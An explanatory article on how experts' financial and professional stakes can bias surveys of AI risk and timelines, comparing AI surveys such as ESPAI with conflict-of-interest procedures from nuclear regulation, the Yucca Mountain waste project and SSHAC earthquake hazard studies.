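# Handling stakeholder interest in expert surveys of AI risk and timelines

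## What is a stake in an expert survey, and how can it change the result?

Expert surveys on artificial intelligence (AI) collect researchers' estimates of when machines will match human abilities and how likely the technology is to lead to catastrophe. Data alone cannot settle either question, so the answers rest on judgment. Many of the people with relevant knowledge also have money, jobs or reputations that depend on how AI fares. Nuclear engineers, seismologists and climate scientists faced the same problem earlier and wrote procedures to handle it.

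Suppose a survey team asks a machine-learning researcher who owns shares in an AI company for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad, and she answers 2%. She may privately think 10% but write 2% because alarming results could bring regulation and lower the value of her shares. She may sincerely believe 2% after years among colleagues who would all like the danger to be small. Or she may have felt comfortable buying the shares because she already judged the danger small, in which case they did not distort her answer. The survey team cannot tell from the number alone which explanation is true.

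### Small panels and mass questionnaires

Expert elicitation is a structured way to obtain experts' judgments, usually as probabilities, on questions that data alone cannot settle. Granger Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, stresses that the judgments should be carefully reasoned and warns against using the method as a cheap substitute for research.

Expert elicitation in its most thorough form involves a few people and a lot of their time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a ten-step version in its 2024 *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities*. A project team defines the question, gives every expert the same data, and trains them in probability and common errors of judgment. In workshops, each expert presents an estimate with reasons, and the others challenge it. The experts need not agree. The team combines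 their judgments into one distribution and records each person's contribution. One such project, on how fires cause electrical faults in nuclear plants, had four experts making judgments, three more supplying technical knowledge, four people integrating the results, and three peer reviewers. The NRC has found that workshops become hard to manage with more than six or seven experts making judgments.

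A mass questionnaire gives up nearly all of this to reach more people. The best-known AI example is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), run by the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 people took part in the 2023 round, 15% of those contacted. Everyone contacted had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues. Each respondent worked alone on a partly random selection of questions, and nobody cross-examined the answers.

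Some formats fall between discussion and averaging. In the Delphi method, for example, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and may revise their own. Baret, Révai and colleagues, who tried several formats for the OECD's work on measuring AI capabilities, recommend discussion where the experts are few and varied or the questions complex, and averaging where there are many experts or many questions. When they tried Delphi, experts said in the meeting how they would change their ratings but did not go back to the form to change them.

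A survey's format determines how much one person's stake can move the result. If the shareholder shades her answer from 10% to 2% in a panel of five, the panel's average falls by 1.6 percentage points. One of the ESPAI extinction questions had 1,321 answers, so the same shading would move the average by about 0.006 of a point, too little to protect her shares. Stakes can noticeably change a mass survey only if they push many respondents the same way or affect who the respondents are. One interested person can seriously distort a panel's result, but the facilitator knows about her shares and can ask for her reasons.

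### Stakes, conflicts of interest and strong views

A stake is anything an expert stands to gain or lose from the answer or from how people receive it. Shares in an AI company are the obvious example, but a professor who has told the public for ten years that AI is harmless also has a stake, since a survey result that contradicted him would embarrass him.

A conflict of interest is narrower than a stake. It is a circumstance, usually a present financial or professional tie, that could lead a reasonable person to question an expert's objectivity. The shares are a conflict of interest, but saying so does not accuse their owner of dishonesty, because the definition concerns her situation, not her character. Some stakes are not conflicts of interest. A doctoral student who hopes to work for an AI company one day has a stake in the industry's reputation, but the IPCC's *Conflict of Interest Policy*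 (2024), which governs the UN's climate assessments, would not count a job the student has not yet applied for.

A strongly held view is a firm position on the issue itself. Many official policies call it "bias" and treat it separately from a conflict of interest. For example, a retired philosopher with no investments who thinks all talk of superintelligence is confused has a strong view but perhaps nothing to gain. The distinction between a view and a stake is less clear if the philosopher has published three books on the subject. Removing people with strong views can make a panel worse. The IAP's *Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, written for study panels of the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, observes that a panel may need one strong view to balance another, and recommends deciding case by case.

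A stake may cause motivational bias, which leads experts to report something other than what they believe or distorts the belief itself. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, give the example of a bidder who underestimates a project's cost to win the contract. They also point to people who are too optimistic about when their software will be finished, even without outside pressure and with nothing to gain from a wrong date. The bias can also be pessimistic, as when analysts choose "conservative" estimates of a possible harm. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt consider every motivational bias hard to correct, unlike some errors of reasoning, which disappear once someone explains the logic.

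### Five points at which a stake can enter

Who chooses to enter a field can bias a survey of its experts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of the audience at a Harvard talk, raises the possibility that career selection biases the AI researchers in ESPAI towards low estimates of danger, presumably because people who expect disaster are less inclined to build the technology. Knowledge of the technical difficulties could push the other way. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), on preserving people for possible later revival, similarly warns that practitioners are probably optimistic both because they chose the field and because they have money in it. Disclosure forms, confidentiality and payment do not correct for this selection, since the answers may be sincere and the people who would have disagreed went into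 other work. A survey team can add outsiders, such as experienced forecasters or researchers in neighbouring disciplines, but they will usually know less about the technology.

Next, the surveyors draw up the sampling frame, the list from which they choose whom to invite. The results can depend heavily on this list, as an early survey shows. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) put the same questions to four groups in 2012 and 2013. One question asked respondents to assume that machines able to do most human professions would exist, and to estimate how likely the long-run effect was to be an existential catastrophe.

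| Group | Invited | Replied | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 (65%) | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 (10%) | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 18% |

If the organisers had invited only the conference-goers, the average estimate of the chance of catastrophe would have been about 22%. With only the Greek association and the most-cited authors, it would have been about 7%. The groups differed far less on dates, with median years for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence ranging from 2040 to 2050. Strong views probably explain more of the gap on catastrophe than money does, since Müller and Bostrom describe the groups as coming from different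 theoretical camps.

A published rule for choosing which experts to survey, such as "every author at these six venues last year", stops organisers from filling the list with people they know. Asking experts to recommend others gives weaker protection, because people tend to recommend colleagues who think as they do. In one study by Baret and colleagues, the project's existing experts had suggested 119 of the 170 experts on the list. Under any rule, organisers must still decide who counts as an expert, but reporting each group's answers separately at least lets readers see how that choice affected the results.

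The result also depends on who chooses to reply. Visitors to the general-intelligence conferences made up 20% of the people Müller and Bostrom invited but 42% of those who answered. Weighting each group by its share of invitations would lower the overall figure from 18% to about 12%. Even that correction relies on non-respondents in each group thinking like respondents, which is doubtful. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI and a keynote speaker at one of the conferences, refused to take part and called the questionnaire "biased" and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents to reconsider and got three more answers. These gave no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but three answers are too few to support much.

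Later surveys could also be skewed by who chooses to respond. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) received responses from 111 experts, an estimated response rate of 10%, and warns that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study with 272 participants, gives a similar warning about experts who volunteer.

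The first ESPAI round, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), took sensible precautions. The team kept the questionnaire to twelve minutes, promised confidentiality, and left the subject out of the invitation so that people with strong opinions had no special reason to open it. The team also compared the demographics of 406 respondents with those of 399 people who had not answered. This ruled out a large bias from the traits it covered, but it could not show whether the two groups held the same opinions about AI, which is where a stake would show. Repeated panels help with a related problem, because they can show individuals changing their minds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points to one such panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions the same people repeatedly, though those who declined to join remain unknown.

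Once a respondent starts the survey, her stake can change what she believes and what she reports. Confidentiality helps with what she reports, since her employer will never see the answer. A proper scoring rule also helps in principle, because it pays forecasters the most on average when they state their true probability. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt also suggest hypothetical bets. Suppose she gives 2045 as the year by which human-level AI is as likely as not. The interviewer asks whether she would rather bet on an earlier or a later arrival, for the same prize. If she has a clear preference, 2045 was not her real midpoint, and she can adjust the year until she has no preference.

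All of these remedies close the gap between what experts believe and what they report, but they don't correct a distorted belief. Someone who has talked herself into an estimate of 2% will bet on 2%. Correcting her belief takes argument with colleagues who have read the same evidence and disagree, which a mass questionnaire doesn't allow. The remedies also conflict with each other. The NRC wants experts who are willing to put their names to their judgments in public. This makes them answerable for their reasons, but it also gives an employee of an AI company something to lose by being frank.

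A survey's sponsor can influence both the wording of the questions and the choice of which results to publicise. Müller and Bostrom told invitees that the answers would go into Bostrom's book on superintelligence, and two of their four lists of invitees came from conferences they had organised or hosted. They concluded from the results that the dangers deserved more research. They were open about this, and none of it proves that they tilted the questions. But a sponsor has many ways to influence answers through wording. In the 2023 ESPAI, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every *task* by 2047, and a 50% chance that they could take over every *occupation* by 2116. When Grace and colleagues asked for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the median answer was 5%. Other respondents were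 asked about the same outcome arising specifically from human inability to control AI, and their median answer was 10%, although the second event is only one way for the first to happen.

Grace and colleagues assigned the wordings at random and published the results for each, which is the right remedy but an incomplete one. Deciding before the data arrive which result will be the headline figure and letting critics of the sponsor draft some of the questions would also help. Information about the respondents' shareholdings would not help here.

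The choice of average also affects how much a stake can change the result. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, while the mean is their sum divided by the number of answers. On the broader extinction question, the median was 5% and the mean 16%, because a minority gave very high numbers. If ten respondents in a hundred moved from 5% to 90%, the mean would rise by 8.5 points, but the median would usually stay the same. The median therefore protects well against a small interested minority, but gives no protection when most respondents lean the same way. To look for a shared lean, analysts split the respondents into subgroups, as *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* does with academia, industry and AI safety. A difference between subgroups is at best a clue that a stake affected the answers, since people in industry may answer differently because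 of their pay, what they have seen at work, or the opinions that led them there.

### Why AI questions are hard cases

A forecaster who regularly skews her estimates of the next day's chance of rain is found out within days. One ESPAI question about extinction covered the next hundred years, and others had no time limit. Respondents who misreport on those questions will probably never be found out, and if humanity did go extinct, nobody would be left to collect on a bet. Scoring rules and wagers therefore do the least to encourage honest answers on the question where the stakes are highest. Forecasts of when AI will be able to do specific tasks are easier to check. The 2023 respondents gave 35 of 39 such tasks at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years, so many of those forecasts can be tested while the people who made them are still working. It is unclear how much a good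 record on such tasks should raise anyone's trust in the same person's estimate of extinction.

The other difficulty is that the people with the most relevant knowledge also tend to have a stake. Those who have worked with a company's unreleased models are mostly its employees, and often its shareholders. A survey that excludes them loses information that nobody else has. The NRC's rule excludes experts who work for the companies it regulates, unless their knowledge is unique in the technical community. In AI, that exception could cover a large share of the people a survey team would most want to ask.

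## How did nuclear safety and nuclear waste studies choose experts with ties to the industry?

The NRC's exception for unique knowledge reflects long experience of a field with few independent experts. Most people who understood how a reactor core melts had learned this at a company that built or ran reactors, at a national laboratory, or at the regulator. Radioactive waste was an even smaller field. In *Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation*, Kotra, Lee and colleagues (1996) set out the NRC staff's position on expert judgment for a proposed waste repository. They noted that some key subjects had few experts, and that the known experts had probably already worked with one of the interested parties.

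The people who help the NRC today come from mostly similar places. In its 2024 guidance, the NRC thanks fifteen people by name for their part in three trial elicitations. Seven worked for the NRC itself and four for national laboratories. One worked for Constellation Energy, which runs nuclear plants, and one for the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund. The other two worked for private firms. None had a university affiliation. The list is only a rough guide to who was available, because it mixes managers, reviewers and panel members. Still, a rule against all ties would have disqualified most of the people on it.

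### Reactor accidents and anonymous experts

In the mid-1980s the NRC began a study, usually known by its report number, NUREG-1150, to estimate the risk of severe accidents at five American nuclear power plants. Operating experience provided little or no data on much of what the study team needed to know, such as how an accident would progress once the core was damaged, so the team adopted a formal protocol for asking experts.

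A first draft came out in 1987, and two peer review panels reported on it that year and the next. According to Kotra and colleagues, the panels' recommendations led the NRC to make the elicitation more rigorous and divide it into nine steps for the final report of 1990. The NRC still let experts remain completely anonymous if they wished.

Anonymity protects an engineer who wants to report a high failure rate for equipment her employer sells, but it equally protects a colleague who reports a low one. It also prevents readers from checking whether the vendor's employees gave lower numbers than everyone else. A later study, which the NRC ran jointly with the Commission of the European Communities, was somewhat more open. Its sixteen experts estimated how radioactive material would spread through the air and settle after an accident. The organisers expected them to let their names be attached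 to their probabilities and reasons if needed, for example in an independent peer review.

For nuclear waste, the NRC's commissioners also wanted experts to be willing to let the public know which judgments were theirs, and to declare conflicts of interest and biases at the beginning of the process. Their secretary, Hoyle (1995), recorded these demands in *Staff Requirements* after a staff briefing in June 1995. The commissioners asked how the staff would determine who counted as an expert, and who would make that decision.

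Naming experts does less to keep them careful when their colleagues cannot tell which estimates are implausible. Respectable estimates of how a mountain will behave over the next ten thousand years can differ by a factor of ten or more, so experts can lean towards one end of that range with little risk to their reputation.

### A sponsor with more at stake than its experts

The US Department of Energy (DOE) hoped to bury spent nuclear fuel at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. To get a licence, it had to persuade the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the repository would hold the waste safely for thousands of years. The DOE would also choose and pay many of the experts whose judgments supported its application, and it had a larger stake in the outcome than any of them, whatever ties they had.

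The Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, which reported on the project to Congress, and the National Academy of Sciences had both questioned early on how the DOE would deal with bias and conflicts of interest. Kotra and colleagues report criticism that the DOE relied almost entirely on its own scientists and contractors, with little or no outside review. The NRC's staff had complained since 1989 that the DOE planned to use expert judgment where it should have collected data.

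The State of Nevada suspected that a lack of money explained some of these choices. Its comments on the draft position cited an unexplained steep slope in the groundwater level north of the mountain. The state wrote that the DOE had considered the slope important when it could afford to study it, but that once funds ran short, "some informal expert judgment" had apparently concluded that nobody needed to understand it. If Nevada was right, the sponsor's budget had influenced a technical judgment made without a panel.

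### The 1996 position, step by step

Kotra and colleagues responded with a nine-step procedure. The first step is to define the purpose of the elicitation and how the DOE will use the answers. The second step, choosing the experts, includes most of the safeguards against conflicts of interest.

Selection begins with the people who will run the elicitation. A "generalist" knows the project and how the results will fit into it, and a "normative expert" knows probability and the psychology of judgment. Because they select the panel and shape the questions together, Kotra and colleagues apply the conflict-of-interest criterion to them as well. This is sensible, since a biased organiser can do more damage than a biased panellist. But Kotra and colleagues also allow generalists to come from the project's own staff, which in this case meant the DOE's.

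Kotra and colleagues recommend that the organisers then find candidates by asking for nominations from outside bodies such as the national academies, professional societies, universities and other government agencies. After the NRC's advisory committee on nuclear waste commented on the draft, the NRC staff added private industry, state regulators and public interest groups to the list. These additions brought in nominators with opposite leanings and made it harder for the DOE to fill a panel with people it already knew.

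From the nominees, the organisers pick people who meet five criteria:

- They have the necessary knowledge.
- They have shown that they can apply it.
- Together they represent a wide range of independent opinion and approaches.
- They agree to public identification with their judgments.
- They agree to disclose all potential conflicts of interest publicly.

None of the five criteria requires an expert to be free of conflicts. The criterion on range of opinion comes with advice to choose people who trained at different institutions. Experts with similar backgrounds tend to start from the same assumptions, so five geologists from one department may add little more information than one.

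Experts disclose their interests in a written statement, which becomes part of the record. Kotra and colleagues consider an expert's employer the most frequent concern, especially where the expert earns money from an organisation that is assessing or building the repository. Their other concerns are close working relationships with people on the project, professional gain, and the promotion of a social or political agenda.

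The commissioners had asked for declarations of biases too, but the staff's criteria mention only conflicts. A geologist who had argued for twenty years that the volcanoes around Yucca Mountain were extinct would have had little to declare if she had no money in the project and no political agenda. The staff relied on the variety of the panel to offset strong views like hers. That is reasonable, but a reader of the disclosure statements would not learn that she held such a view.

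An expert who declares a conflict can stay on the panel. Kotra and colleagues do not assume that a conflict will distort an expert's judgment, and they do not want to lose crucial knowledge by excluding people with ties. They ask the organisers to tell the whole panel about the tie and share the conflicted expert's reasoning, so that the others can take both into account. The organisers should also try to include people with different ties or none. The staff added that the DOE could still put its own employees and contractors on a panel.

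How well balance works depends on how the organisers combine the answers. Kotra and colleagues leave the method open but suggest that equal weights may often be best. If five experts all put the yearly chance of a volcano breaking through the repository at 1 in 100 million, and one of them changes her answer to 1 in 10 million, the average nearly triples. If all five start at 1 in 10 million and one drops to 1 in 100 million, the average falls by only 18%. So when an event is rare, one worried outsider can raise a simple average much more than one complacent insider can lower it. A sponsor who wanted a low figure would need nearly the whole panel to give low estimates, so even one or two seats for outsiders matter.

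The next two steps break the problem into smaller questions and give the experts their background material. The sponsor has some influence over both. The DOE objected to letting experts help define the objectives, arguing that this could create financial and professional conflicts, presumably because experts might steer a project towards their own work. In reply, the NRC's staff kept the experts' role but accepted that the organisers, working with the DOE, could limit an elicitation's scope if the organisers recorded any advice to the contrary. The DOE could also assemble the first collection of data and studies. Kotra and colleagues warn that a narrow selection here can bias everything that follows, so the material must cover the full range of views, and the experts can ask for more.

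Training comes fifth and includes a warning about motivational bias. Kotra and colleagues thought careful selection and awareness could generally reduce this bias, and that errors of reasoning were the harder problem. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt later reached nearly the opposite view. Kotra and colleagues' optimism also fits poorly with the rest of their position, since selection cannot do much about motivational bias if experts with conflicts of interest stay on the panel.

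The remaining steps make each person's contribution traceable. The organisers interview every expert in private, ask questions in a uniform way, and record the answers and the reasons for them. They then show each expert the results and note any revisions. If they combine the judgments, they must also keep the individual ones and any serious disagreements. The final report gives every judgment as its author stated it, separately from any later processing. Kotra and colleagues warn that a unanimous or summary opinion without this record will generally not be good enough to support a licence.

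When experts' names, ties and individual estimates are on record, outsiders can compare the answers of people with different employers, as researchers have since done with nuclear cost estimates. This may be the most useful part of the position, because it works even if the organisers misjudged the conflicts of interest.

The procedure left a large gap, however, because it was guidance that the DOE could decline to follow at its own risk, and it covered only formal elicitations. The NRC would still consider informal judgments, the kind at issue in Nevada's groundwater complaint, if the DOE explained and documented them adequately. The review board asked the NRC to explore with the DOE how to limit the biases of experts who gave their judgment informally, but the staff replied that this was outside the document's scope.

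### The volcanic hazard study

The DOE's study of volcanic hazard at Yucca Mountain shows that a claim of compliance can settle little. The DOE needed to estimate the probability that volcanic activity would disturb the repository. Two contractors, Geomatrix Consultants and TRW Environmental Safety Systems, produced the report, dated June 1996. In a letter to the NRC that May, which Kotra and colleagues reprint, the DOE described the study as recently completed and said it had followed each of the nine steps.

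The dates make this less reassuring. The NRC had released the draft position for comment only at the end of February, less than three months before the letter. The DOE's contractors had almost certainly chosen their experts by then. They could still have followed the same nine steps, since these drew on NUREG-1150 and other published protocols. But they would not have learned how from the DOE's own guidelines on expert judgment, issued in 1995. The NRC's staff found that those guidelines had no real procedure for conducting a formal elicitation and did not explain how managers should handle conflicts of interest, and asked the DOE to add both.

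Following all nine steps would not have answered the critics either. The review board wanted balanced panels that included people from outside the DOE and its contractors. The steps call for an attempt at balance, but they set no minimum number of outsiders and explicitly let the DOE use its own people. A panel that the DOE paid for and partly staffed could therefore have followed every step. The NRC's staff warned that a sound process did not guarantee that the conclusions would be accepted, and left it to the DOE to convince a licensing board of them.

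For comparison, the NRC had its own study from 1992 and 1993, in which its contractor, the Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses, asked experts to predict the future climate around Yucca Mountain. Peers nominated the candidates, and the center documented how it chose among them. Each expert wrote a short paper explaining the scientific basis for their judgment, and the team filmed the interviews. The team tried to get the experts to agree, but they held their own views too firmly, so the team combined their answers mathematically.

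Kotra and colleagues conclude from this that an organiser can select experts defensibly even on a short schedule. The evidence is encouraging but not independent, because one of them, DeWispelare, had led the report on the climate elicitation. The center also had an easier task than the DOE's contractors, since it worked for the regulator and was not seeking approval for a repository.

### What the NRC now asks of its own staff

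The 2024 guidance is for NRC employees who run elicitations themselves. It does not replace the 1996 position, so the more permissive rules still apply to Yucca Mountain. The NRC tried the new procedure in three projects before publishing it: the study of fires and electrical faults, an estimate of how often control-room crews make particular kinds of error, and an estimate of the chance that reactor coolant would leak through valves into connected systems.

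The guidance treats representing the technical community, intellectual ownership and avoiding conflicts of interest as separate principles, and the trials tested all of them.

Representing the community means capturing the "center, body, and range" of its views. The experts should be an adequate sample of the field and include leaders who know where its members agree and disagree. This aim can conflict with independence. If most specialists in a subject work for the industry, a representative sample will reproduce any bias the industry has given them. The NRC repeats a related warning from a 1996 paper by Keith that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct.

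A panel can also fall short of this aim for ordinary reasons. The experts in the fire study had to estimate how likely a cable fire was to set off equipment by accident and how long the false signal would last. They spent most of their time on the likelihood. For duration, they produced only two distributions, one for each type of current, although they agreed that the duration depended on many details of the fire. The peer reviewers thought the result probably understated the technical community's uncertainty.

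Intellectual ownership means that the sponsor may own the report, but the panel owns the conclusions. Experts must judge from their own knowledge and not represent the position of the sponsor or their employers. Nobody can verify that an engineer has set aside her employer's position, but the principle gives a facilitator grounds to object when someone else tries to influence the panel.

In the coolant study, employees of the sponsor, the NRC, attended the workshop as observers. They found that the experts had different ideas of what "common cause failure" meant, which mattered because the NRC planned to put the answers into its own risk model. The observers joined the discussion to clarify the term, and the experts felt pressure from them. The lead technical integrator, who leads the elicitation, eventually asked the experts to use the NRC's definition. The observers had a legitimate concern,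 since the NRC could not have used answers to a different question. But experts cannot easily tell when a sponsor has gone from clarifying a definition to signaling which answer it prefers. The NRC now suggests that observers stay quiet until a set time for comments, or that a specialist from the sponsor formally join the panel to supply information without making judgments.

The lead integrator also combines the experts' answers, which can give the integrator even more influence. In the study of crew errors, four "proponent experts" (a role borrowed from earthquake hazard studies) made estimates and defended them. One kept answering the wrong question despite repeated explanations, so the lead integrator left out that expert's judgment. The decision was probably right, but it removed a quarter of the panel's estimates. An integrator's ties therefore deserve at least as much scrutiny as a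 panellist's.

The NRC has become stricter about conflicts of interest than its staff were in 1996. By default, its 2024 guidance excludes employees of the companies the NRC regulates and of their subsidiaries, as well as anyone who receives substantive support from them. The guidance also quotes an earlier report on waste repositories, which recommended choosing among the specialists who have no conflicts. The 1996 staff position, by Kotra and colleagues, was to keep conflicted experts and try to balance them. The difference may partly reflect the intended users, since the 1996 position was written for applicants supporting their own case and the 2024 guidance is for a regulator forming a view.

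The exclusion covers the NRC's licensees but not the NRC itself, whose employees also have stakes, for instance in methods they helped develop. The coolant study had no formally appointed peer reviewer, and an NRC employee filled the role. The NRC requires reviewers to be independent of the project, but it had commissioned this study, and the reviewer had helped write the guidance that the study was testing.

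A panel that excludes a plant's employees can still depend on the plant's owner for information. The coolant study needed design information that only the owner had. The owner's staff had to find it, get it approved internally and submit it formally to the NRC. Some of the most important details arrived about a week before the interviews began, which left the experts little time to use them.

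## How did earthquake hazard studies separate advocates from evaluators?

Seismologists developed the role that "proponent experts" played in the NRC's study of control-room errors. They did so after two large projects in the late 1980s disagreed about the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory ran one project for the NRC, and the utilities' Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) ran the other. The projects covered 56 of the same sites and reached significantly different results.

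### Two studies of the same plants

A seismic hazard analysis estimates how often the shaking at a site will exceed a given strength. Analysts have to know where earthquakes start, how often each size occurs, and how shaking fades with distance. The eastern United States has few large earthquakes on record, so analysts had to rely on expert judgment for much of this information.

According to the NRC's 2012 *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies*, Livermore's mean hazard was systematically higher than EPRI's for shaking with a yearly chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, the range that usually contributes most to a plant's earthquake risk. The gap persisted after Livermore revised its treatment of uncertainty in 1993.

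The regulator's study had produced the higher hazard and the industry's study the lower one, so it would be natural to suspect the sponsors. But when the NRC and the DOE looked into it, they found that an important part of the gap came from how Livermore's experts had described earthquake rates. Seismologists commonly use the formula

log₁₀ N = a − bM

where N is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude M or more, a reflects how active the region is, and b reflects how quickly numbers fall as magnitude rises. The two parameters should move together, because both have to fit the same record.

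Suppose a region has one earthquake a year of magnitude 4 or more. The values a = 3.6 and b = 0.9 fit that record, and so do a = 4.4 and b = 1.1. The first pair implies a magnitude-7 earthquake about every 500 years, and the second about every 2,000. An analyst who treats a and b as unrelated will also combine a = 4.4 with b = 0.9. That implies a magnitude-7 earthquake every 80 years, and six times as many magnitude-4 earthquakes as the record shows. Averaging all four combinations gives a rate of large earthquakes three times as high as averaging the two that fit. An error like this can raise the hazard estimate even if no one wants a high answer.

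One of Livermore's five ground-motion experts gave estimates well outside the range of the other four, which had a large effect on the mean. EPRI avoided this problem because its project team made the ground-motion estimates itself, but this gave the team direct control over a crucial part of the industry study's result.

The two projects also treated their experts very differently. Livermore's experts filled in questionnaires, asked for whatever data they thought they needed, and never met in a workshop. Livermore did not attach their names to their answers. EPRI formed six teams, each with a seismologist, a geologist and a geophysicist, gave them all the same database, and held workshops where they discussed rival hypotheses. There was little sign beforehand that these differences would affect the results much.

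The NRC, the DOE and EPRI sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which began work in 1993 with seven members. It was originally asked to resolve the disagreement, but soon decided that recommending a better method would be more useful than working out which study was right. The committee's 1997 report, NUREG/CR-6372, attributed the differences mainly to procedure. Experts who never met could disagree only because they had made different assumptions. They had received too little feedback on what their answers implied, nobody was clearly responsible for the results, and earlier studies had no good way to handle an outlying expert whose view lacked support in logic or data.

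This diagnosis was plausible but not thorough, since the committee chose not to search the two studies for specific errors. It was also one that the sponsors of both studies could accept. Wang (2005), in a *Comment* on a later critique of the process, objects that the committee dealt only with procedural problems, when technical problems in hazard analysis may have been a main cause. The mistake with a and b fits either account, because it was a technical error that a workshop would probably have exposed by showing the experts how many earthquakes their answers implied.

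### Judging models instead of counting opinions

The outlier raised a more general problem. If a panel consists of advocates, its average depends on how many people from each camp the organisers invited, as it did in Müller and Bostrom's survey. The committee's solution was to stop treating experts as a sample of opinions and make some of them responsible for judging all the opinions, including their own. The NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*, published in 2018, define the roles as follows:

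- A resource expert presents data impartially, including their limitations, and does not recommend how to use them in the hazard model.
- A proponent argues for a particular model and defends it under questioning, but has no part in deciding its weight.
- An evaluator assesses all the relevant data and models, whoever produced them.
- An integrator builds the hazard model from that assessment and is responsible for representing the uncertainty.

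In practice, the same people evaluate and integrate, and the NRC calls them the technical integration team. They record their conclusions in a logic tree. If three published equations predict how shaking fades with distance, each gets a branch and a weight, say 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each branch splits again at the next uncertain question. Every path through the tree gives one estimate of the hazard, and the weight of that estimate is the product of the weights along the path.

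The tree should capture the "center, body, and range" of technically defensible interpretations. The center is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range is its upper and lower limits. The team has to leave out any model it considers indefensible and explain why. It may not give such a model a token weight, such as 5%, to seem inclusive, even if the model has a well-known proponent.

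The NRC concedes that no quantitative test can show whether a team has captured the right distribution, which is why the process is needed. Confidence has to come from how the team worked and from the reviewers who observed it. This is weaker assurance than checking forecasts against events.

### Study levels, workshops and reviewers

The NRC lets sponsors choose among four levels of study, depending on how much assurance the regulator needs.

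| Level | Who builds the model | How outside experts contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A technical integration team | Mainly through existing data and publications |
| 2 | A technical integration team | The team also contacts proponents |
| 3 | A larger technical integration team | Resource experts and proponents appear at formal workshops |
| 4 | Several experts or teams, each with its own model, under a facilitator | Resource experts and proponents appear at formal workshops |

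Cost and effort increase most from Level 2 to Level 3. The NRC considers Levels 3 and 4 to provide roughly equal assurance.

A Level 3 study has at least three workshops. In the first, resource experts present data and the team identifies the questions that matter most to the hazard. In the second, proponents of rival models debate each other and answer the team's questions. The team builds a preliminary model in working meetings between workshops and defends it at the third workshop, where the peer reviewers can question the team directly.

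A sponsor may already have chosen a reactor design that can withstand only a certain amount of shaking, and the NRC warns that this can tempt people to steer the model towards an acceptable result. It suggests showing early results only in relative form. For example, the analyst can divide every ground-motion value by the base-case value at a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000. The team can then see which choices matter but not whether the plant would pass. An experienced seismologist will still usually know which choices raise or lower the hazard.

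The participatory peer review panel follows the project from the start, while the team can still correct mistakes. Its members review the plan, attend the workshops, send observers to working meetings, and comment in writing. They check both the technical reasoning and whether the team followed the process. They are supposed to judge whether the team has justified its model, not whether they agree with it. At the end, they write a closure letter, and the NRC regards a study as successful only if the panel endorses both the technical reasoning and the process in that letter.

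The reviewers must serve as individuals and not represent their employers. The NRC also wanted them to reach a consensus and make every effort to avoid a minority view at the end. A consensus gives a regulator a clearer verdict, but the push for one could pressure a lone reviewer who thinks the others share a bias.

### What an advocate has to give up

Suppose a geologist on the team has published a model in which a nearby fault is inactive. She can argue for it at the second workshop if everyone knows she is speaking as a proponent. Afterwards she has to treat it like any other model, which means examining its assumptions, testing it against observations where possible, justifying the weight she gives it, and accepting that the team may reject it. At an earthquake study for Yucca Mountain that began in 1994, the organisers handed out hats labelled "evaluator", "proponent" and "TFI" (technical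 facilitator/integrator) to remind people which role they were playing.

According to the NRC, some people who switched roles in this way disclosed weaknesses in their own models or even recommended against using those models. This suggests the role can change how people behave, although the evidence is anecdotal and comes from an organisation that promotes the process.

If a team member repeatedly favours one side, the team's leader has to raise the problem, and must arrange for the member's removal if they cannot or will not change. The rule depends heavily on the leader's judgment, because a member who gives her own model a slightly generous weight, with a respectable reason, is harder to spot than one who argues openly for it at every meeting.

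A 2004 EPRI study of ground motion showed that people do not become evaluators by default. One integrator was responsible for the model and used a panel of experts as a sounding board. The experts acted as proponents throughout because they were neither on the integration team nor responsible for the result. The NRC concluded that later projects needed larger teams whose members all considered the wider community's views and took joint ownership of the final model. Joint ownership probably helps because members who must defend the whole model have less reason to argue for one branch of it.

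### From the 1997 report to the 2018 guidelines

The 1997 report described the process in general terms, concentrated on Level 4 and gave little guidance on how to run a smaller study. The 2012 guidelines, NUREG-2117, drew on fifteen years of projects and gave detailed steps for Level 3. They also recommended against calling the process "expert elicitation". Decision analysts use that term in a narrower sense, which suggests that experts arrive with answers for an interviewer to extract. SSHAC experts share data, question each other and learn during the project.

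The 2018 guidelines, NUREG-2213, set minimum requirements for Levels 1 and 2 and made five features compulsory at every level: defined roles, objective evaluation, integration, full documentation and independent peer review throughout. The NRC wants all future SSHAC studies to use this version, although it does not invalidate the earlier ones.

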